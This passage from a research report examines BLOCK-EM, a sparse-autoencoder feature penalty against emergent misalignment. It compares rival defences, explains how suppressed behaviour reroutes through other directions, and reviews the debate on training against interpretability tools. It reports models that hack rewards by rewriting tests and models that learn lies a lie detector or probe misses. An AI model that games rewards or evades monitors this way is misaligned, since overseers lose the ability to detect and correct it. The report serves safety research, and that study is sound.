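The rescaling matters a great deal, since the last pair had a similarity of 0.57 without it. But an intervention supports the finding that the directions differ. Removing the medical model's own direction while it ran cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent, whereas removing the code model's direction from it did not reduce them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports similar directions among models trained on advice or general chat, but low and sometimes negative similarity between those models and models trained on code. In one of its tests, removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model made another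 model more misaligned.

The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers obtained the directions. An average over misaligned answers can capture their subject and style as well as their harmfulness, while the method with identical words cannot. Unlike both methods, BLOCK-EM selects 20 features by their effect on general prompts. Even if most of each domain's direction is specific to that domain, 20 features may cover enough of the shared part to block the broad behaviour.

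Given these results, insecure code is the most informative of BLOCK-EM's six transfer tasks, because it differs most from financial advice. Encouragingly, the financial features did reduce misalignment on insecure code. The 93 per cent average is weaker evidence about this task than it seems, because the other five tasks are all bad advice.

The tasks may also share superficial properties, because all the training sets derive from the work of Wang and colleagues. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how such properties can mislead. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent recovery turned out to be largely due to a difference in response length. Nothing suggests that length explains BLOCK-EM's transfer, but a test on bad data from an unrelated source would be stronger evidence than a seventh dataset from the same source.

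### Other models

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the full procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In both models, features found with financial advice substantially reduced misalignment across the six tasks. Average incoherence did not rise, and performance on the narrow tasks fell moderately. The paper plots these results as curves without a summary percentage for either model, so it is hard to tell whether the method worked as well as in the main experiment.

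The procedure carried over to new models, but each model needed its own SAE and target features. An SAE's encoder accepts vectors of one fixed length, and the activation vectors have 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B and 3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Even if the lengths matched, the old features would not work, because training starts from random weights and the same direction ends up representing different things in different models. A feature that encourages villainy in one model might correspond to nothing in particular in another.

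A developer who changes models therefore has to repeat all the preparation. Moving between fine-tuned versions of the same model is much easier, and the experiments depend on this because they apply one fixed SAE to Llama before, during and after fine-tuning.

All three models are small, and emergent misalignment seems to depend on size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, one DeepSeek and one Qwen model, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity rose with size (correlation 0.67). This is hard to reconcile with a rate of 40 per cent in an eight-billion-parameter Llama, though differences in training data, learning rate, test questions and the definition of a misaligned answer could all contribute. The models where the problem may be worst are more than 20 times larger than any with BLOCK-EM results.

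Whether training uses LoRA or full fine-tuning also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, LoRA produced misaligned answers in 3.4 per cent of cases and full fine-tuning in only 0.3 per cent. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced them in about 22 per cent. They think a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding task separately, so it relies on a harmful persona already in the model, while full fine-tuning can learn the task without that persona. On their account, bad medical advice is close enough to general harmfulness that full fine-tuning on it makes the model broadly misaligned anyway. All the BLOCK-EM runs used LoRA. Full fine-tuning might need different target features, or give the model more ways to avoid the penalty.

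Drake and Eberstadt also found a case where intervening on the right direction during training increased misalignment. While a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, they steered its activations away from the misalignment direction. With the steering turned off after training, the model gave misaligned answers 50 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent after ordinary training. Steering away from random directions did not raise the rate. Their explanation is that the model learned to shift its activations further in the harmful direction to offset the steering, and continued to do so after the steering stopped. A feature loss adds nothing to the activations, so the model has no such steering to offset. Still, intervening on the right features may not help in every model or on every dataset.

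A non-exhaustive search in October 2026 found no independent replication of BLOCK-EM. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), by other researchers, compares defences that act during training but does not include a feature loss. The evidence for BLOCK-EM on all three models therefore comes from one team, using one set of test prompts and one pair of judges. The team has published its feature sets, so repeating the main experiment should take fairly little work.

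### Other behaviours and training objectives

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested their loss, BLOCK-EM, only on emergent misalignment. SASFT, CRISP and the robot method SOUL have suppressed quite different things, but each uses its own formula and way of choosing features. Their results support the general idea of a feature penalty, but don't show whether BLOCK-EM would work on language switching or flattery.

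A penalty on changes in features has also worked outside language models. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) applies one to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It penalises adding or removing features during fine-tuning, but not changing the weight of those the model already uses. The fine-tuned model kept more of its original features than one trained with an ordinary penalty on the distance between representations. The method is closer to FPO than to BLOCK-EM, because it is meant to keep the model reliable on unfamiliar images and no harmful behaviour had to be identified first.

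BLOCK-EM's training sets consist almost entirely of deliberately bad answers. Someone fine-tuning a model in practice is more likely to have a few bad examples among many good ones, or to reward bad behaviour without noticing.

Reinforcement learning offers a more natural test. A model may learn to earn its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, and this can make it misaligned in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced this with open models and open software. The models hacked their rewards consistently and then showed egregious misalignment on some tests, but the rates were neither high nor consistent across tests. A defence would be harder to evaluate in this setting than on a model that gives misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

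Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, but the search found no DPO or reinforcement learning experiments that tested BLOCK-EM's loss or any other SAE feature loss aimed at emergent misalignment.

In principle, the loss would be easy to add to reinforcement learning. The developer could run both the model and its reference on each answer the model writes during training and penalise the differences as before. Reference activations could not be stored in advance, because the answers change as the model learns. But the penalty would cover text that the model actually produces, which a fixed training set does not guarantee. Reinforcement learning often runs for far more than 92 updates, however, and BLOCK-EM's effect already weakens when SFT continues for several passes over the data.

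The closest method with published experiments is in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which deals with models that rewrite the tests for a programming problem instead of solving it. Answers that cheat in this way score higher along a direction in the activation space associated with hacking. The method uses these scores to reduce the credit that cheating answers receive in GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares answers within a group. The penalty for answer i is

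p_i = α max(z_i, 0)

where z_i measures how far the answer's score lies above the group's average and α sets the strength. An answer with a below-average score gets no bonus, because a bonus would encourage the model to lower its score along the direction as a new way of cheating.

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, where the first solved the task honestly and the second rewrote the tests. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, giving credits of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training favours cheating as much as honest work. If the penalty lowers the second reward by 0.6, the credits become 1.59, 0.12, −0.86 and −0.86. Training then favours the honest answer and barely reinforces the cheating one.

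This penalty is one-sided and computed from internal activity, like BLOCK-EM's, but it isn't a feature loss. The direction doesn't come from an SAE, and no gradient flows from the penalty back through the activations. The penalty only changes how much each finished answer counts in training, much like the offset that Bhalla and colleagues added to DPO. If every answer in a group cheats to the same degree, their scores are equal and the penalty has no effect, whereas a feature loss would still push the chosen features down.

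## How does a feature penalty compare with other ways of limiting what fine-tuning teaches?

A feature penalty usually requires an SAE and a search for the right features. Several other methods need neither. They hold the model close to its starting point, alter its activations during training, change the training prompts, or add harmless data. At least one has produced results similar to BLOCK-EM's, though in a different experiment.

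### Staying close to the reference model

The least specific defence is a KL penalty. It adds a term to the task loss equal to λ times the KL divergence between the trained model's next-token probabilities and the reference model's. The developer doesn't have to know what might go wrong, but the term penalises every change in the outputs, including useful ones.

Suppose the reference model is almost certain of one token and the training answer contains another. If q is the trained model's probability for the new token, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is about −log(1 − q), so the loss at that token is

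−log q − λ log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1 the new token can reach a probability of 0.91, and with λ = 1 only 0.5.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 on algebra exercises in which the symbols for operations such as addition and multiplication swap meanings. The model solved 30 to 38 per cent of them after ordinary SFT, but at most 1 per cent with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which models rarely see in fine-tuning. The model answered 45 per cent of those correctly with the penalty and 42 per cent without it. By the formula above, a λ of 0.1 should leave room to learn the symbols' new meanings, so the failure on algebra may come from how the experiment scaled the penalty or how long training ran.

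LDIFS, which penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original models' whole activation vectors at every fifth layer, barely reduced emergent misalignment. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.01 to 1 made almost no difference to the results, so the penalty may have been too weak. The result is therefore not clear evidence that a penalty has to target selected features.

### Changing the activations during training

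Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), removes a chosen direction from the activations while the model trains. It adds no loss term. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the later layers receive

x′ = x − (x · d) d

In the toy SAE from the first chapter, x = (2, 1) and feature 1 has the direction d = (0.8, 0.6). Removing the component of x along d leaves x′ = (0.24, −0.32). Strengthening the feature at that layer can then no longer lower the task loss, so fine-tuning on the task doesn't push the model to do it. With a feature loss, strengthening the feature can still lower the task loss, but the added term penalizes it.

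Ablation doesn't hold the feature at its old level, and once the developer switches the ablation off, later layers receive a component that was missing during training. The choice of direction also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, removing the wrong direction after training increased misalignment. Neither of the two comparisons below includes concept ablation, so they don't show whether it works better or worse than BLOCK-EM.

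Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues (2025), adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. As Kaczér and colleagues describe the method, the developer has the model answer a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt to be evil and once with a prompt to be helpful. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a vector e. During training, the developer adds a multiple of e to the activations x, so that x′ = x + αe, and stops adding it afterwards.

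The method works by shrinking the gradient that would otherwise train the evil tendency into the weights. For a single token, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. If a harmful answer's next token has a probability of 0.05, the gradient pushing its score up has a size of 0.95. If the added vector has already raised the probability to 0.9, the size is only 0.1. The vector supplies the evil tendency, so the weights don't have to learn it. The same mechanism seems to work in reverse in Drake and Eberstadt's finding that steering away from misalignment during training can backfire, since lowering the harmful token's probability makes the gradient larger.

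### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting also limits what fine-tuning teaches, but it changes the training prompts instead of the loss. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B on programming answers that cheat by hard-coding the result of a visible test. They added an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and left it out at test time. The model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every training answer was a cheat. The answers presumably still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

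The method also worked on three other faults: a false link between a restaurant's ambience and a good review, agreement with a user's wrong math answer, and abusive replies on Reddit. The training data in these settings taught both a useful skill and a bad habit, as flawed real-world data often would.

If inoculation works by making the bad answers likely in advance, the prompts that most strongly bring out the behaviour before fine-tuning should work best. In four of five cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it worked as inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen coding experiment, none of the prompts made the model cheat before fine-tuning, yet they still worked. The model may have learned during fine-tuning to connect cheating with the instruction.

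The effect of inoculation prompting depends heavily on wording. Training with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the effect. Training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less but mostly left it just as willing to confirm wrong answers. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

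Even so, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* says that frontier deployments use it. *Conditional misalignment* cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Its main known weakness is that the behaviour can return when a test-time prompt resembles the inoculation prompt.

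### BLOCK-EM against four rivals

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with a KL penalty, preventative steering, inoculation prompting and inference-time steering, using the same six domains of bad data as in their transfer experiment. For each method, they averaged the relative reduction in misalignment and the relative change in narrow-task performance across the domains. At similar task performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the other four methods.

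The paper plots the other methods' results without giving exact figures to compare with BLOCK-EM's 93 per cent. It gives the most detail on the KL penalty, for which Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried nine values of λ from 0 to 1. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty typically harmed performance on the narrow task more than BLOCK-EM did. BLOCK-EM outperformed it with all three feature sets (of 20, 42 and 100 features) that they tested across the six domains. For inference-time steering, they tried one version with SAE features and one with linear probes, and reported the better one.

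The two researchers ran and tuned every method themselves, and they knew their own method best. Inoculation prompting is especially easy to underrate in such a test because its effectiveness can depend on a single word in the prompt.

The choice of measure also favours BLOCK-EM. The narrow task is to give bad advice, so a method scores lower if it makes the advice better. This is a fair test of precision, which BLOCK-EM was designed for. But a developer whose data contained bad financial advice by accident would want to remove both the bad advice and the broader misalignment, and a less selective method might do that better.

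### A comparison by another team

Kaczér and colleagues did not test an SAE feature penalty, but they give figures for most of its rivals. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on insecure code and on subtly harmful answers about law, medicine and security. They measured misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain. The averages over the four datasets, in per cent of answers, are:

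| Method | General, 7B | Training domain, 7B | General, 32B | Training domain, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

These figures support some of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's findings. The KL penalty and preventative steering nearly eliminated the general misalignment, but they also removed much of the narrow behaviour. In the 32B model, preventative steering cut harmful medical answers from 64 to 3 per cent. Both methods also made answers to general questions more coherent. In the 7B model, incoherent answers fell from 18 per cent to 1 per cent with the KL penalty and to 4 per cent with preventative steering. By contrast, BLOCK-EM slightly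 increased incoherence in its own experiments.

The last row is the most serious challenge to BLOCK-EM. This method, which Kaczér and colleagues call Interleaving++, mixes extra harmless examples into the training data, here 5 per cent more. It chooses them by comparing the average loss per token of several deliberately misaligned models, L_mis, with that of the aligned model, L_al:

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

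where ε is a small number that keeps the score from growing too large when L_al is close to zero. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one doesn't, so training on it should work against the misaligned persona. The method also drops refusals, because too many of them made the model's general answers less coherent.

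In the 7B model, mixing in selected data reduced general misalignment by about 95 per cent and left the narrow behaviour intact, matching BLOCK-EM's headline result. Like BLOCK-EM, this method needs misaligned copies of the model, but it doesn't need an SAE or steering tests. The copies don't have to be trained on the same kind of data, since advice-trained copies also helped choose examples that protected against misalignment from insecure code. In the 32B model, the reduction was smaller, about 85 per cent, but adding more selected data increased it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not include data mixing in their comparison, so it is still unclear which method is better.

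The team's own method also did best in this comparison. Each score in the table comes from a single training run, and the team chose the settings on the 7B model. Inoculation prompting used one general instruction, to be an evil and malicious assistant, but Wichers and colleagues found that specific instructions tend to work better. Inoculation prompting did much better on the 32B model, perhaps because larger models follow such an instruction more fully.

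The ranking can also change with the form of training. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 66 to 91 per cent. It also reached 91 per cent with inoculation prompting and 88 per cent with the KL penalty, but it fell to 38 per cent with preventative steering at the strength used above. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and the added vector probably made those answers worse.

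Self-Modeling Interventions adds a comparison on GPT-4.1, which became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Mixing in examples where the model reports on itself worked better than either inoculation prompting or mixing in ordinary instructions. At the largest proportion, the mixed-in examples increased the training set by 50 per cent, while inoculation prompting added no examples.

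### What inference-time steering can cost

Training-time methods may do less harm to general knowledge and reasoning than clamping features while the model runs, though neither comparison measured this directly. As the first chapter described, O'Brien and colleagues made Phi-3 Mini refuse more dangerous requests by clamping a refusal feature, but its exam scores fell. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with a gentler setting. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60 to 80 per cent, while accuracy fell from 68 to 59 per cent on MMLU and from 79 to 61 per cent on grade-school mathematics.

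Clamping a feature for Western philosophy in Phi-3 Mini sometimes reduced accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to stay on, whatever its subject, rather than from refusal in particular. On MMLU, the model steered towards refusal also picked option C far more often than any other, so some of its wrong answers reflected a bias towards C rather than lost knowledge.

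A plain safety instruction in the system prompt lowered the success rate of attacks that build up over several turns from 56 to 29 per cent, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 68 per cent. The strongest steering lowered the success rate to 33 per cent but reduced accuracy far more. Steering did better on single harmful requests, where the instruction raised refusals only to 70 per cent.

These results are a reason for caution about constant amplification, but less so about suppression, because turning down a feature that is usually off changes most activations very little. A feature loss also doesn't intervene on the model's activations after training, and SASFT caused no visible harm on average in benchmark tests. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured only misalignment, coherence, refusals and the narrow task, not general knowledge or mathematics, so their comparison doesn't measure how well BLOCK-EM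 preserves either one relative to steering.

### Which method suits which case

If no SAE exists for the model, the other methods are easier to try first. Inoculation needs only a sentence, and Kaczér and colleagues computed the vector for preventative steering in less than one GPU-hour. A feature penalty is more attractive when someone has already published the SAE and the target features, as with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

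A developer who can't say what might go wrong can only use general measures, such as adding a KL penalty or mixing in ordinary good data. The other methods require some idea of the fault, but not always an exact one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training. Models given data about rogue behaviour or misuse at this stage became less misaligned when later trained on risky advice, even though the earlier data did not specifically cover such advice. Ordinary inoculation prompting still worked better within the training domain and about equally well outside it.

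The choice also depends on whether the unwanted behaviour helps the model fit its training data. Switching into Chinese doesn't help the model reproduce a Thai answer, so a penalty on Chinese features barely conflicts with the training objective. An inoculation prompt would help little in this case, because the training answers contain no fault that the prompt could account for.

The opposite case is training on programming answers that cheat, where the model has to predict the cheating to lower its loss. A penalty on cheating features would therefore oppose the task loss on every example. Inoculation lets the model fit those answers while tying the cheating to an instruction that users won't normally give. When the model should keep the narrow behaviour but not generalise it, as in BLOCK-EM's experiments, the best candidates are a penalty on carefully chosen features and a small amount of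 well-chosen safe data.

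## Why can the suppressed behaviour come back?

BLOCK-EM's best results come from a single pass over the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. With a λ of 3,000, about 32 per cent of answers to the test prompts were misaligned after two passes, or roughly 184 weight updates. The figure after one pass of ordinary SFT is 40 per cent, so by then the penalty gave little protection.

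A higher learning rate doesn't explain why the suppressed behaviour comes back. The longer runs used a constant rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵. In the single-pass runs, the rate started at twice that and fell steadily to zero, so the average was the same.

Misalignment came back in the longer runs even though the feature loss stayed near zero throughout. The 20 target features stayed within their limits, at least on the training text, so the task loss had not simply outweighed the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true. The target features may have changed their meaning, the layers after the penalty may have learned to work around it, or the model may have found other directions at or before the penalised layer. Recovering a behaviour through features or directions that the loss does not cover is called rerouting.

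### Did the features change their meaning?

The SAE stays fixed while fine-tuning changes the model. If the model's internal directions shift, the encoder row that once measured a villainous voice might measure something else, and the penalty would then suppress that instead.

To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 during the longer training at a λ of 3,000. The squared error and cosine similarity both stayed stable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also cite earlier studies in which SAE features kept their function when a base model became a chat model.

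This is reassuring but far from conclusive, and they call it a lightweight sanity check. If fine-tuning made two features swap roles, the SAE would rebuild the activations just as well as before. Only 20 of about 131,000 features are targets, so they could drift without visibly changing the average error. A more direct test would be to steer the retrained model with the original 20 features and see whether they still have the same effect. The published steering scores for those features come from the original selection, before the longer training.

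### Did later layers work around the penalty?

Layers 21 to 32 get no gradient from the penalty, so they could learn to produce misaligned answers from activations that satisfy it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer training with the later layers frozen, and misalignment still returned. Misalignment can therefore return without changes in those layers, although such changes may contribute when the layers are trained. The result also weakens the first explanation, because frozen layers respond to each direction in layer 20 exactly as they did before. If a target feature's meaning did drift, what activates the feature must have changed, not how later layers use it.

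### Did the model use other directions?

Two experiments used activation patching, which copies activation vectors from one model into another while the second runs. Both copied vectors from the original model into the model where misalignment had returned.

In the first experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the vectors at one layer for the prompt tokens only, then let the model answer normally. Replacing them at a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later. They treat this as weak evidence that the earlier layers matter. An early replacement changes the input to every later layer, so it would probably have a larger effect anyway.

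The second experiment, which gave a clearer result, replaced the layer 20 vector at every generated token with the one the original model computed for the same text. Misalignment fell from 32 per cent to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 per cent refusals. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights cannot produce the misalignment without a contribution from layer 20 or earlier.

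But this patch replaces all 4,096 entries of the vector, so it shows how deep in the model the signal arises but not which directions carry it. The result would have been the same if the original 20 features had carried the signal.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their full feature search on the retrained model to look for other directions. The 20 best features from this search averaged 14 points on the combined steering score, compared with 24 for the original set. So some features in layer 20 could still control misalignment, though less strongly. Some of the gap may arise because part of the score measures how far a feature can repair the misaligned model, and a less misaligned model leaves less to repair. The other part comes from steering the original model, so it shows that a feature can cause misalignment but not that the retrained model relies on it.

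Finally, they combined features from both searches into a set of 100 and repeated the longer training. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 at every stage and penalty strength they compared. This supports the idea that the original set left gaps. But the new set is also five times as large, and larger sets generally suppress more misalignment wherever their features come from. A comparison with 100 features chosen without the retrained model would show whether using that model to choose features helps beyond making the set larger.

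Based on the tests, the most likely explanation is that the behaviour comes back through directions at or before layer 20 that the feature loss does not cover. The original features could also be responsible. The loss is applied only to answers about finance, so these features could stay low there and still rise on the general test prompts. The second search would probably have found them again in that case, but measuring them on those prompts would show whether they rise.

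### Why gradient descent finds the other direction

A small example shows why a penalty can work at first and fail later. Suppose two directions in a model can produce a behaviour that lowers the task loss. Let u and v be how strongly the model uses each one. The first is ten times as effective, so the total behaviour is u + 0.1v, and the task loss is lowest when this equals 1. Only u has a penalty:

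L = ½(1 − u − 0.1v)² + (λ/2)u²

Both start at zero, with a learning rate of 0.1. Without the penalty, the behaviour reaches 0.995 after 50 steps, almost entirely through u. With λ = 9, training goes like this:

| Steps | Part from u | Part from v | Total behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

After 50 steps the penalty appears to have suppressed the behaviour, but the task loss still has a gradient that increases v, and nothing opposes it. By step 3,000 the behaviour is almost fully back, while u is close to zero and the penalty has nearly vanished. A developer who watched only the feature loss would miss the behaviour's return.

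A larger λ wouldn't help, because the behaviour would reach 0.63 after 1,000 steps even if u stayed at exactly zero. Penalising v as well would help, but only until the behaviour returned through a third direction. The time this takes grows with the inverse square of the direction's effect on the behaviour, because a weak direction gets a small gradient and each unit of growth adds little to the behaviour. A third direction half as effective as v would take about four times as long. This is consistent with the lower misalignment when 100 features are targeted. It also suggests why a larger set might only delay the return, since 100 directions leave almost 4,000 of layer 20's 4,096 dimensions free.

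The example assumes that the task rewards the behaviour. SASFT's training data don't reward switches of language, so they put little pressure on the model to produce them through other features. BLOCK-EM is an intermediate case because its data reward bad financial advice but not broad misalignment. A direction for bad financial advice alone would also satisfy the task, so the return of misalignment suggests that directions with broader effects are easier for training to use.

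Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives a similar warning about a related method, which removes the part of the gradient that lies along an SAE feature's direction. The company argues that if the data require a concept, the model will eventually express it in another way. For example, training on basic maths written in pirate speech teaches both skills, and removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns pirate speech in another way.

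Goodfire tries to avoid fighting gradient descent, and names preventative steering as one of its inspirations. In the toy example, preventative steering would already bring the sum to 1, so the task loss would not push u or v up. But the model would not learn the behaviour at all, which may be why preventative steering also removed much of the narrow behaviour in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues.

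### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Rerouting can also undermine monitoring that uses features or probes. If training teaches the model to misbehave without activating a feature, developers can no longer rely on that feature to detect the misbehaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general argument in 2022, in a list of difficulties on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He also wrote that none of the difficulties on the list is impossible to solve given a century and unlimited retries, but he is concerned that developers of very capable AI will have neither.

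In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a rule that developers should train a model on its outputs and reserve interpretability tools for checking it. He called training with those tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

BLOCK-EM's longer runs support part of this argument. By the end, the feature loss was near zero, yet the model gave misaligned answers about a third of the time. But the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, and a new search with it found other features that affected misalignment, so training had not ruined the SAE as a whole.

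Some interpretability researchers think a blanket ban on using model internals in training goes too far. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), notes that safety researchers at several organisations already work on such training. He does not know whether using it on frontier models would do more good than harm, but he thinks it could plausibly help a lot and that failing to find out would be a mistake. He also sees little immediate risk or benefit, because adding it to the systems that train frontier models would be very awkward. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* says the practice deserves its bad reputation but defends it under certain conditions.

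Goodfire accepts that a simple penalty on a probe can train a model to evade the probe. In its work on hallucinations, it used a probe to set rewards in reinforcement learning, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model that processed the trained model's text. Because the probe didn't use the trained model's own activations, the model couldn't raise its reward by rearranging them. Goodfire reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

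Goodfire also suggests using different tools for training and for testing. Training needs fast tools such as SAEs, while a final check can use slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate the model's internals. Critics reply that training will push the behaviour into whatever the tools miss or mislabel. Goodfire partly agrees, because tools built on the same assumption about how models represent concepts may have the same blind spots. It calls its proposed solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

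Defenders can also point out that training on outputs has a form of the same weakness, because a model can learn to produce answers that only look good. It is therefore useful to compare how the two methods fail, which requires experiments.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one prompt, a finance chief asks an AI app if anything unusual has happened recently. The app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies any incident.

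The lie detector is a linear classifier on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 per cent of the data, then used it to help label the rest. In their simulation, a truthful answer is worth 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2, which represents a human rater who prefers the lie and doesn't notice that it is false. These values set how often the simulated rater prefers each answer, and the detector affects training only through those preferences.

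They then trained models on the labels with either DPO or GRPO. The outcome depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. With GRPO, the trained model lied in more than 85 per cent of its answers once the rate fell below about 70 to 75 per cent. With DPO, it lied in fewer than 25 per cent at realistic detection rates, and the figure changed gradually. Three of the models show the contrast:

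| Method | Lies caught by the detector (%) | Deceptive answers after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 | 8 |
| GRPO | 57 | 93 |
| DPO | 82 | 15 |

The GRPO models learned more than a general habit of lying. If the detector catches 70 per cent of lies, an ordinary lie scores 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 on average, far less than a truthful answer, so lying raises the reward only if the model finds the kinds of lies that the detector misses. A model trained with GRPO can find them because it tries many answers and learns which ones score well. With DPO, the model learns from a fixed pair of answers for each prompt, so it has much less opportunity to find them.

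A stronger KL penalty also kept the model honest, because it held the model close to its starting point, which was already fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, deception fell towards zero as the penalty grew. With a weak penalty, about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed one template that opened with "[Responding with caution]".

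These results complicate Goodfire's case for the frozen copy. Cundy and Gleave also ran their detector on the original model's activations, so the trained model could not evade it by changing its own activations, but it still did so by changing its wording. A frozen copy prevents only the first kind of evasion, and how much that matters depends on how easily wording fools the detector.

The experiment covers one dataset and small models, and its simulated rater is simpler than a person. It does not measure how useful an answer is apart from its honesty. Cundy and Gleave also tried a detector built on SAE features, which generally did worse than the one built on raw activations. This is a disadvantage for SAE-based training because the detector's accuracy mattered so much.

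### Penalising a probe directly

A feature loss gives the model more direct information than a label does, because its gradient passes through the activations. Two studies apply this kind of penalty to linear probes, which have the same form as a feature's pre-activation.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on toxic internet comments and added a toxicity probe's output to the loss. They also ran DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, using either a probe or a text classifier to choose the less toxic one. Afterwards they tested held-out probes, which were trained before fine-tuning but not used in it, and retrained probes, which were trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic answer above a random harmless one, so guessing gives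 0.5.

| Training | Toxic answers (%) | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT with probe penalty | 35 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The penalty did little damage to the probes, but it reduced toxicity by only three points, or three answers out of 100. With DPO, the probes stayed more accurate when a probe had chosen the preference pairs than when a text classifier had, so detectors can lose accuracy even when they aren't used in training. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and warn that the results are noisy.

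*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found a much sharper failure and a possible remedy. The researchers trained two models that already comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. Each model wrote answers, and the loss penalised activations on the harmful side of a probe's boundary. A KL term kept each model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

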